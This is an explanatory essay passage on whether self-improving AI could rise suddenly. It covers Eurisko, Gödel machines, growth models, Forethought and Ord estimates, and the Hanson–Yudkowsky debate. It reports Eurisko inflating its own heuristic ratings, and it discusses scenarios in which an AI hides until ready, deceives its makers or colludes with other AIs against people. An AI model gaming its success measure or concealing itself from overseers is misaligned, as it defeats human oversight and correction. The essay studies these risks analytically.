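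The 57th layer was much like the 56th, and Yudkowsky argued that steady work can have an abrupt result if it pushes a process across a threshold. He contrasted an AI whose improvements each trigger 0.9994 more with one whose improvements each trigger 1.0006. By the formula above, one improvement leads to a total of about 1,670 in the first case and has no limit in the second. Fifty years of disappointing attempts at self-improvement would then not rule out a sudden success. But the same failures would be expected if no design ever got *k* above 1, so the comparison can account for them but is not evidence of a threshold.

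Fermi could also measure his pile and predict how it would behave. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of its atomic bomb project, measurements during construction showed that the pile would reach critical size before the planned sphere was complete, so the builders changed its shape. Fermi announced beforehand which movement of the control rod would start the growth. Nobody in the 2000s could do anything comparable for an AI. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, retells the story and acknowledges that people are very far from modelling AI even a fraction as well. It reasonably treats this ignorance as grounds for caution, but the same ignorance makes it hard to say how likely a runaway is.

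Another difficulty is that improvements, unlike neutrons, are not all alike. One change might make a program 1% faster, while another lets it solve a new kind of problem. Saying that the first improvement triggers 1.0006 others "of the same size" requires choosing a scale, and the choice can change the answer. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. He does show that the most extreme growth, which heads towards infinity within a finite time, looks the same on many scales. Less extreme growth, the kind a real AI might show, depends more on the scale.

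A reactor contains so many neutrons that their average behaviour determines the outcome, but an AI project may depend on a few lucky ideas. Suppose each improvement has a 55% chance of leading to two more and otherwise leads to none, for an average (*k*) of 1.1. A chain that starts from one improvement still has an 82% chance of dying out. A few failures therefore don't prove that *k* is below 1, and even a promising design may need several attempts.

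The case for a sudden rise also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which *k* does not measure. When *k* is 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. Fermi's pile completed those in two minutes, but an AI that needed a week for each round would take 22 years.

### Eurisko, the nearest thing to a test

Eurisko, the best-known attempt at a program that improves its own methods, was twenty years old when Yudkowsky wrote. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began work on it in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. Both programs relied on heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as looking at extreme cases of a concept. AM used them to discover concepts, and Eurisko was also meant to discover new heuristics.

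Lenat and Brown wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was limited because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Letting a program study heuristics as one more field seemed an obvious remedy, and it was also practical. Lenat's earlier report, *The Nature of Heuristics*, pointed out that a program cannot run molecular biology experiments by itself, but it can record its own behaviour and check which of its rules work.

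The remedy was much harder than Lenat expected. AM had worked by making small changes to its mathematical concepts, which Lenat had written as pieces of code in the programming language LISP. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* in 1983 that LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code for a useful concept often produced another useful concept. When he applied the same kinds of change to heuristics, the results were almost always useless or worse. He had to design a new language that broke each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, so that a small change to a slot would usually make sense. The program stored other concepts in the same way. The journalist George Johnson described its entry for an energy gun in a war game about fleets of spaceships, which had one slot for the kinds of thing the gun was and another that led to its firing range.

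That game gave Eurisko its most famous success. Players designed a fleet within a fixed budget and entered it in a tournament. Eurisko simulated many battles against itself, and the resulting fleet won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules a week before the next year's contest, and Eurisko won again. They then told Lenat that they would cancel the competition if he entered a third time, according to Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg's Alignment Forum entry on the program. Lenat also applied Eurisko to seven other tasks, including number theory and the design of three-dimensional computer chips, and reported that it had found some powerful new ideas.

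Lenat gave Eurisko its starting concepts and heuristics for every new subject, and between runs he reviewed the results and kept what he found promising. He credited about 60% of the first tournament win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won without the other. On Yudkowsky's scale, Eurisko was a useful assistant to a programmer.

Eurisko improved itself in small ways. Each heuristic had a quick test to see whether it might apply and a slower one to make sure. The program recorded how long its tests took, so it could find and correct a heuristic whose quick test had become the slower of the two. Lenat wrote that this happened many times. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a weak AI would begin by improving small parts of itself, using simple measures of success.

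Larger changes failed. Lenat had stored the rules that controlled the whole program in a form that Eurisko could edit, so that it could improve them. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", and blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. Some heuristics also received higher ratings than they deserved. One listed itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, which made Eurisko use it more often. This could happen because Eurisko could change its own measure of success, and raising the score was easier than improving the work.

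Progress in each subject slowed once Eurisko had used up what Lenat had put into it, and he had to enter more by hand. He concluded that programs needed to start with far more knowledge of the world, and moved on to Cyc, a project to write down common sense for computers. By the domino test, Eurisko's improvements led to some further improvements, but too few to keep the chain going.

Yudkowsky read the episode more hopefully. He thought that Eurisko's results were significant and unprecedented, though perhaps mildly exaggerated, and that researchers had been wrong to treat the program as a failed theory instead of reusing its methods. He guessed that they hadn't done so because Lenat's code was not public and the system was too complicated to rebuild quickly. Eurisko was the closest thing to an experiment that anyone had, and it stalled at the step the argument depends on, though one program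 by one author can't show that every self-improving system would stall.

### A machine that changes itself only with proof

A year after Yudkowsky's paper, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a way to rule out harmful changes. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the change will help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

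The machine starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world, and it need not be a good one. The other searches for proofs. It works from a list of axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever is known about the environment, and the machine's own starting program. The aim is to maximise utility, which in the standard case is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

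*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r* is the reward at each step, *t* is the present step, *T* is the last one, and E means the expected value.

The proof searcher tries out pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a possible proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher *u* than leaving the program alone. When it finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself. Leaving the program alone would mean continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later, so a valid proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore called each change globally optimal. The change is the best one only relative to the axioms, the available time and the original search method, and a different starting point could lead to a better machine.

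The design answers the objection that a program's reasoning about rewriting itself must be circular. It also avoids Eurisko's trouble with bugs, provided that the axioms are true. But Schmidhuber acknowledged that the demand for proof excludes some good changes. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. One of those truths might be that a certain rewrite would help, and the machine would have to forgo that rewrite even if it had unlimited time. Schmidhuber noted that one can even construct environments in which the machine never finds a useful proof.

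Time is a more serious limit in practice. Searching all possible proofs in order of length takes exponentially longer as the proofs grow. Schmidhuber's machine instead tries short programs that generate proofs, which is much quicker when a long proof follows a simple pattern. He showed that this method has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors, which can be enormous. In searches of this kind, each extra bit in the shortest program that yields the proof can double the time needed, so a hundred extra bits could multiply it by about 10³⁰.

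To prove that a new method of learning will help, the machine would also have to reason about everything it will later learn and do, in a world that its axioms describe only roughly. If the axioms are wrong about the world, the machine may make a bad change even when its proof has no errors. Schmidhuber's paper was purely theoretical and reported no machine that had improved itself in this way.

He was not troubled by the limits of proof. If nobody can prove that a change is useful, he wrote, "then humans cannot do much either". Yet people improve software every day without proving anything. They try a change, measure the result and keep it if it seems to help, which is roughly how Eurisko worked. A seed AI that had to make many improvements would almost certainly have to work this way too, and so accept changes that might contain mistakes, including mistakes in the parts of itself that judge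 later changes.

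## Why might it improve faster than people can follow?

Even if each improvement led to another, the process could take centuries, so an argument for sudden danger must also include reasons to expect speed. Yudkowsky and his colleagues gave five: computer chips work much faster than neurons, software is easy to copy, spare computing power may already be available, the human range of ability may be narrow, and modest changes to the brain seem to have brought large gains in human evolution. Some of these would only give an AI a fast start, and whether its progress would then keep accelerating is a separate and harder question.

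### Chips and neurons

A neuron can fire about 200 times a second. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky contrasted this with chips that carry out billions of sequential steps a second. A chip that carries out two billion steps a second is ten million times faster than a neuron, and a mind sped up by that factor would do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

The brain makes up for its slow parts by using a great many of them at once. Yudkowsky estimated that it has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse passes 200 signals a second and each signal counts as one step, the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ steps a second. Matching that would take ten million chips that each perform 2 billion steps a second. One such chip, simulating the brain signal by signal, would need almost four months to reproduce one second of thought. Yudkowsky accepted that the brain had far more raw computing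 power than any supercomputer of the time.

Yudkowsky still expected an AI to have an advantage, because simple, routine reasoning might not need all of the brain's computing power and could run orders of magnitude faster. In a blog post, *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he guessed that the brain works in parallel mostly to look up stored answers that it is too slow to work out. If so, a mid-sized computer cluster might do high-grade thinking much faster than a person, with less total computing power. A reader called this "patently false" and compared the brain to a graphics chip, which actually performs huge numbers of calculations in parallel, but neither of them had a measurement that could settle the question.

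Faster thinking also doesn't shorten experiments. An infinitely fast thinker would finish a research project in a tenth of the time if waiting for results took up a tenth of the project, but only in half the time if waiting took up half. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* cited the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as a case where any mind, however clever, has to test its ideas. An AI that studies its own program has an advantage over a physicist because most of its experiments run on computers, but some of them may involve training a large new system from scratch.

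Yudkowsky (2008) warned against judging the speed of a finished AI by the speed of AI research. Physicists took years to build the first reactor, but the chain reaction inside it ran at the speed of neutrons. The comparison works well for an AI's individual thoughts, but it applies to the AI's improvements to itself only if they come from thought alone.

### Copies and idle computers

Training a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while copying a program takes about as long as loading it. Yudkowsky suggested in 2002 that AIs might also share memories and skills directly, instead of having to explain them as people do. He was unsure whether an AI project would want separate individuals at all. He wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, so the same hardware might do more as one large mind.

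A thousand copies of an AI would make progress less than a thousand times as fast as one, because researchers duplicate each other's work and lose time coordinating. If each doubling of their number raised the rate of progress by half, a thousand copies, or about ten doublings, would work about 57 times as fast as one. Copies of a single AI might do worse than that, since they would share its blind spots. The gain would still be enormous, but it would stop growing once the copies filled all the available computers, until someone built more machines or the AI learned to run on less computing power.

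The size of this gain depends on the hardware overhang. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected a "glut of hardware" because most AI researchers in 2010 thought software was holding the field back. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, and the right software arrives 15 years after the hardware became good enough for it, the money that would once have run one copy runs 1,024. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also described how such a jump could happen without a long wait, if a promising prototype attracted $100 million and the money bought a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would produce anything like a thousand times the intelligence, but said such doubt was unreliable when nobody could do the calculation.

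If hardware is the main limit on AI, most of the overhang disappears. People would reach general AI by building ever larger computers, and the first such AI would need nearly all the power of the largest computers of its day. A smaller overhang might remain, because training an AI can take far more computing power than running it, and the computers that trained it could then run copies of it.

### The narrow human range

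Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 chapter that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice, chimpanzees and every other possible mind, though people tend to imagine them at opposite ends. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady pace would seem stupid for a long time, and might then pass from below the least able human to above the most able within a month or so. He did not find this exact scenario plausible, mainly because he did not expect the pace to be steady, but it explains how even a smooth rise could take people by surprise.

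Even if the range of human ability is narrow, an AI could take a long time to cross it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates two questions, how much more capable than humans an AI could become and how much time and how many resources that would take. The narrowness of the human range is mostly relevant to the first. Chess programs entered human tournaments in 1967 and did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997, so they spent thirty years within a range that should have been tiny. People were improving these programs, so the chess record doesn't show how quickly a self-improving program would have crossed the same range. But it is evidence against the idea that any steadily improving machine must pass through the human range very quickly.

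An AI may also have no single position on the scale. A program can be far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at conversation, so it would pass the human level separately in each skill.

### What evolution got for its trouble

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that modest changes can have large effects. Over about five million years, brains tripled in size relative to the body, and the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning, became twice as large as expected for a primate with a brain that size. He pointed out in 2002 that computing power, doubling every 18 months, would match this combined sixfold increase in 3.9 years. In 2008 he added that fairly steady natural selection had enlarged these brains gradually, yet people had gone abruptly from living in caves to building skyscrapers.

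He was more cautious in *Hard Takeoff*, where he wrote that the difference between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, because the two lineages had been separate long enough to evolve a good deal of new machinery. He also included a counterargument in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue in which a believer says that evolution showed no sign of diminishing returns on brains. A sceptic answers that sexual selection probably explains this, in which case brains may have grown because mates liked the results, whatever their practical value.

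By 2013 Yudkowsky had changed his interpretation of the fossil evidence. In *New report*, the post announcing his paper on the returns from reinvesting intelligence, he wrote that brain growth is evidence that each addition to the brain became more worthwhile for survival and reproduction, presumably because the wiring was improving too. Brain growth is not direct evidence of how much intelligence a bigger brain adds. This weakens the comparison with computing power, because running the same program on six times as many chips is different from growing a brain sixfold while its design improves.

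By Yudkowsky's figures, modern humans have existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years, and they spent most of that time without farms or skyscrapers because knowledge had to accumulate first. An AI could start with all of that knowledge, which is a good reason to expect it to improve quickly. But the long delay also means that some of the progress that seems to come from better brains came from culture.

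### Putting the disagreement into an equation

None of these five reasons shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged these diminishing returns and admitted that the net rate of improvement was hard to estimate. They expected it to be high, both because of the glut of hardware and because humans are only the first and "possibly dumbest" species able to build a technological civilisation. But the glut of hardware concerns the start of the process, and the room for greater intelligence concerns where it could end, so neither shows whether each step will take more or less time than the one before.

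Later writers made this exact with a growth equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*ᵃ

Here *I* is the AI's intelligence, *t* is time and *c* sets the initial pace. The exponent *a* determines how strongly the rate of improvement depends on *I*. Doubling *I* makes improvement 41% faster if *a* is 0.5, twice as fast if *a* is 1, and four times as fast if *a* is 2. Each case in the table starts at *I* = 1, with *c* = 1 per year.

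| Exponent *a* | *I* after 0.9 years | *I* after 0.99 years | Time to reach *I* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 61 years |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.999 years |

In the last row *I* equals 1/(1 − *t*), so it reaches infinity after exactly one year. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, a narrower meaning than any the futurists gave the word. Nobody in the field seems to believe a real AI would reach that point. The equation would stop fitting before then, perhaps after *I* had risen a great deal.

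The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart at first. After five weeks, *I* is 1.10, 1.10 and 1.11, a difference far too small for any test of intelligence to detect. Someone watching the early weeks could not tell from these figures whether *I* would take a year or a lifetime to reach 1,000.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that a process which feeds back on itself should either "peter out" or "go FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion of ability. He thought it was unlikely to unfold at a pace comfortable for people, because the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. The equation only partly supports him. Steady exponential growth does require *a* to be exactly 1, but the AI can keep improving without exploding even if *a* isn't precisely chosen. With *a* at 0.5, for example, it is 36 times as intelligent after ten years and still improving.

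One reader also pointed out that the growth constant can take any value, and asked why Yudkowsky did not estimate it. The speed of growth depends on this constant, *c*, as well as on *a*. With *a* at 2 and *c* at 0.01 per year, the singularity is a hundred years away, and very little happens for decades. With *a* at 0.5 and *c* at 100 per year, *I* passes 2,600 within a year despite diminishing returns. Fast chips, extra copies and idle hardware are all reasons to expect a high *c* or a high starting point, which would make the rise fast even if it never accelerated.

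Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate the course of a hard takeoff, because real progress would include jumps, bottlenecks and lucky insights that the feedback would magnify. Another reader asked how he could then be confident that the process would not take a convenient length of time. He replied that one can be unsure where an asteroid will go and still know that it has to pass through a small gap to hit the Earth. That is a fair answer if manageable speeds are only a small part of the possible range, but the growth equation alone does not show that they are.

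### What the exponent means for research

Ord explains that recent economic models break the exponent down into two parameters that describe research. The first, λ (lambda), is how much extra researchers help. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and is lower if they get in each other's way. The second, β (beta), is how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is 0 if they never do. If β is 1, each doubling of what a field has already achieved halves the percentage gain that the same researchers make in a year.

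With a fixed number of human researchers, finding ideas gets harder and nothing makes up for it, so percentage growth slows. The result changes when AIs do the research on a fixed stock of chips. An AI that becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies, which amounts to doubling the number of researchers. That adds λ to the exponent:

*a* = 1 + λ − β

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the shortage of easy ideas. With λ at 0.6, for example, the exponent is 1.2 if β is 0.4 and 0.8 if β is 0.8. Small errors in either λ or β can change whether the predicted progress accelerates.

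The growth in this model is in efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and has little direct bearing on intelligence. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But he notes that even an AI with unlimited computing power might not excel at every kind of task, especially where no one has a clean way to score its answers automatically.

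### Why waiting times matter

The growth equation assumes that each gain feeds back immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, Ord drops that assumption and finds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent models suggest. AIs improve in rounds, and each round takes time because someone or something has to design, train and deploy the next system. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

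With *a* = 2 in the equation, *I* reaches infinity after one year. If the gains feed back only every three months, *I* is about 3.7 after one year, about 3,200 after two years, and over two million three months later. The delay removes the singularity, because there are only so many rounds before any given date and each adds a finite amount, but it only postpones the explosive growth.

For a true singularity, the time between generations must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, gave an example in 1985. If computers take two years to double in speed, and AIs running on those computers then speed them up, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. *Takeoff Speed*, a later blog post that questions such models,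 describes a hypothetical AI that makes its third breakthrough on 25 January, reaches one a day by 20 March and makes one every second by the night of 29 March. Those dates roughly fit a pattern in which each breakthrough takes a tenth less time than the last.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already redesign the software around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it capable, so the gains would soon run out. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, the doublings stop getting shorter after the fourth one. From then on, computers become 16 times faster every year, compared with 1.4 times at the start.

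Ord expects a similar sequence for AI. Growth would start at the pace human researchers set, speed up as AIs took over the work and shortened each round of improvement, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off at some limit.

For anyone worried about losing control of a self-improving AI, how fast it improves over the next few years matters much more than whether it eventually reaches a singularity, where its ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord compares two imaginary loops. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* of the time of the first round, and each round multiplies the AI's ability, *A*, by 2 to the power *A*. This loop never reaches a singularity. In the second, the rounds shorten very slightly faster and add less each time, and this loop does reach one. If the first round takes a year and *A* starts at 1, the first loop raises *A* to a number more than 600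 digits long in just over two years. The second takes about a century to reach infinity, and after fifty years has improved *A* only seventyfold.

### Three loops with different delays

Generation times vary so much because an AI can contribute to its own improvement in different ways. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three feedback loops in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build and run chip factories with the help of robots. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates. Effective computing power counts both the chips and how efficiently the software uses them.

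| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Possible growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

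AI research that improves AI software is the feedback loop with the shortest delay, but it is also the least likely to accelerate. It would accelerate if each doubling of research effort produced more than one doubling of software efficiency. Software research has produced between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings, depending on the field. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, that adjusts for other kinds of progress. Robots that build robots are more likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many more, but factories take years to build.

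Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip design, then production, with each feedback loop adding to the earlier ones. It gives software and chip design together a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three a 90% chance. These figures leave out regulation, conflict and other ways people might slow progress, so the overall chances are lower. They are also judgements based on data from human research, which may be a poor guide to research by AIs.

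Forethought estimates that effective computing power could in theory double about once a day at most, compared with once every three months recently. At that rate the software loop would reach its estimated limit in forty days, less time than it now takes to train one leading model. Daily doubling would therefore require far shorter training runs or some way of improving a model without retraining it. Adjusting an existing model is already much quicker than training a new one, but nobody knows how much improvement such adjustments can produce.

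The slower possibilities in Forethought's analysis include a burst of software progress that fades after about a thousandfold gain. Another is a gradual rise that doesn't accelerate until robots are building the factories. This gradual rise would be hard to miss because it would need mines, power stations and construction sites. A software explosion could happen inside existing data centres, where only a few companies might see it.

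### How fast is too fast?

The argument for danger applies even if a hard takeoff is much slower than the overnight event of the popular picture. Yudkowsky and colleagues described the worry in 2010 as an AI that reaches superintelligence "more rapidly than researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures", which makes the relevant speed relative to how quickly people can respond. It took 23 years from the first use of nuclear weapons to the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire them. If AI brought ten years of progress every year, 23 years of progress would take a little over two years.

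Ord uses the same tenfold figure to argue that a speed-up can be dangerous even if growth never accelerates beyond it. It would help the people building AI more than those who have to understand it, legislate for it or make it safe. New models would arrive with larger jumps in ability, so society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. The speed-up would also widen the gap between competitors. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equivalent to two and a half years at today's pace.

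Readers of *Hard Takeoff* disagreed about how much time would be enough. One argued that an AI able to rewrite an AI textbook would first have to pass through many weaker stages, which might give people years or decades of warning. Another thought that even six months would not help, because the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to act. This reply depends on claims about the AI's goals as well as its speed, because to hide, the AI must already be able to deceive its makers and have a reason to do so.

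If AI improved quickly, people could use it to help with safety research, forecasting and drafting laws, which might shorten months of work to days. It would do less to speed up elections, court cases and treaties, which take time partly because many people have to be persuaded and given a chance to object. For this reason, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for improving slow institutions before an explosion begins, and for agreements to share power afterwards. Ord suggests the smaller step of requiring leading AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes them. If regulators had current figures, a steady fall in that time would show them how long they had left to act.

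## What did critics say against a sudden rise?

The economist Robin Hanson accepted much of the case for speed. He thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that the world economy might then double every month or even every week. But he doubted that one machine or project could leave everyone else behind. He argued about this with Yudkowsky in 2008, mostly in November and December, on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. The exchange included Yudkowsky's posts *Hard Takeoff* and *Surprised by Brains*, and the Institute later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

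Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful", and understood Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10%. Hanson still agreed with him that some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence friendly. He compared the scenario to global warming, which he considered a real problem that took too much attention away from other problems.

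### UberTool

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Many tools help improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, where tool A makes a better B possible, B a better C, and C a better A. If the circle is short and each link is strong, they can all improve quickly. UberTool believes it has found an exceptionally good set of such tools. It plans to use them to improve one another over many rounds, keep the main results to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

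Hanson thought the historical record was discouraging. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history had effects large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Three cases are too few to show how likely a fourth is, and Hanson thought another might be overdue. He objected to the idea that a single company could contain the whole burst, when farming and industry had spread across many peoples and firms.

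Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and his team was skilled, yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

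Yudkowsky answered that a company like UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of the human brain, and that even farming "sets too low a standard". He thought Engelbart had failed because too little of what the team produced increased the team's own ability. A mouse saves a programmer time but doesn't make the programmer more intelligent.

### The unchanged brain

Yudkowsky made the same point about the whole of economic history. His 2002 paper had distinguished growth in knowledge from changes to the mind that produces it. He now called the brain a "protected" level, which keeps working in the same way while everything else changes, and argued that Hanson's growth statistics all came from periods when the brain had stayed the same. For example, engineers who thought at human speed had doubled computing power every couple of years. He saw no reason to expect the same pace from minds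 that ran a million times faster.

His example of a different kind of step was an AI assigned to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories, which it treats like any other programming problem. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself and start its next task with a better memory. A person who invents a better filing system still has to use the same brain to remember where the files are.

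Hanson called Yudkowsky's theory untested and tried to test it. If changes to the thinker matter most, the greatest accelerations in history should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. He compared this ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record and found that perhaps two matched the smaller accelerations and none matched the greatest. More recently, the arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar factors, though under the theory the arrival of humans should have raised them by far the most. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was little help to farmers.

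The test is evidence against the rule that changes to the thinker always outweigh other changes. But the test is rough, because growth rates in prehistory are uncertain and no past case includes a mind that redesigns itself. Hanson himself put the chance that his pattern would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson relied on concepts that thousands of economists had tried out on many kinds of growth, and he distrusted ones that Yudkowsky had devised himself. Yudkowsky complained that the workers in Hanson's models were just like people, only cheaper and more numerous. Hanson did expect the first machine intelligences to be computer emulations of particular human brains, which he guessed would take two to six decades. Yudkowsky replied that adding workers is a poor substitute for improving them, which was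 the point of his earlier comparison between one human and six chimpanzees.

Hanson answered that any model useful for forecasting world trends has to leave out detail. That is true, but he left out the detail in dispute. Economists have tested their growth models on human workers, so the models' good record gives little guidance about workers who can change their own design. Yudkowsky had no tested model of such workers either. He could offer only what he called loose, qualitative conclusions, such as that progress "should speed up here", and could not say by how much.

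### Would one project keep its lead?

Hanson listed conditions that make competitors more or less equal. One competitor can get far ahead when a few design choices are crucial, or when a prize goes to whoever takes it first. The gaps shrink when information leaks and when competitors share standards or need supplies from each other. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results, a difference Hanson attributed mainly to information becoming easier to copy.

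*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page that collects objections with short replies, includes a similar argument from the writer Katja Grace. She suggests that humans pulled away from other species because species share almost none of the information that makes them successful, whereas people share a great deal. The page also lists a related objection, that people could keep up with an AI by adopting its advances, since engineers copy technology all the time. The reply is that the AI might keep its improvements secret, and that people could not install them in their own brains anyway. The point about brains is correct, but it concerns the gap between AIs and people, and a rival company could still install a stolen or leaked method in its own AI.

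Hanson therefore imagined a large AI industry with paying customers, common standards and shared material, in which AI as a whole might advance very fast without any project getting far ahead. Yudkowsky thought this left out the main danger to people. Even if AIs kept pace with one another, people would fall behind, and the AIs might agree to push humanity aside. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves and would not want to undermine these by attacking people. Here the two disagreed about what AIs would want and how they would cooperate, rather than about speed.

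Yudkowsky thought an AI's rise could take as little as a week, since a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in that time, but he said that a rise lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Secrecy is harder for a project that needs customers, investors or many chips, so whether one could stay secret that long depends partly on how expensive AI turns out to be.

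### Deep insights or a mass of content

Towards the end of the debate, Hanson traced the disagreement to whether AI improves mainly through its architecture or its content. He defined architecture as a system's most important and least modular features, and content as the many small pieces that designers can add or replace separately. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, they can buy, copy and share it, so no project is likely to get far ahead. If a few architectural discoveries make an enormous difference, whoever finds them first might keep them to themselves.

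Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and so gave it just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought even this was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world, which would require more insights or more powerful ones. In his nine years as a computer researcher he had seen nothing like that, only endless variations on a few recycled ideas about architecture.

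In a later post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the people and businesses on it fit together, but nobody expects to find a brilliant theory of cities that would let someone build a vastly better one from scratch. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought minds work well for the same reason. The comparison assumes what it is meant to support, since a mind might depend on general principles in a way that a city does not. But it does show that something can be extremely valuable and complex without depending on a few simple principles.

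Hanson also appealed to Lenat, who wrote Eurisko and concluded from it that programs need far more knowledge. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but thought Lenat had wasted his time on its successor, Cyc. Hanson thought that anyone who rated Eurisko so highly should take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless string of letters and seeing what it could still do. He said Deep Blue would play chess just as well, while Cyc would be left with a little mathematics and logic. He added that one could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but could not explain to it what they mean. Hanson objected that replacing all the words a person hears and speaks would also leave that person unable to hold a conversation, so the test proves little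 about understanding.

Yudkowsky saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things, and thought it came mostly from architecture, which came mostly from deep insights. Examining this belief, he wrote that he had exhausted himself on a daily walk asking how much of AI came down to large insights and how much was "unavoidable nitty-gritty". Neither he nor Hanson had evidence that could settle the question. The language models of the 2020s do not fit either view neatly. They depend on enormous amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content, but they learn from it through a general method, without anyone entering it fact by fact.

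### The AAAI panel

During this debate, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, was preparing its own assessment. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Nearly all were established AI researchers, and the list does not include Hanson or Yudkowsky.

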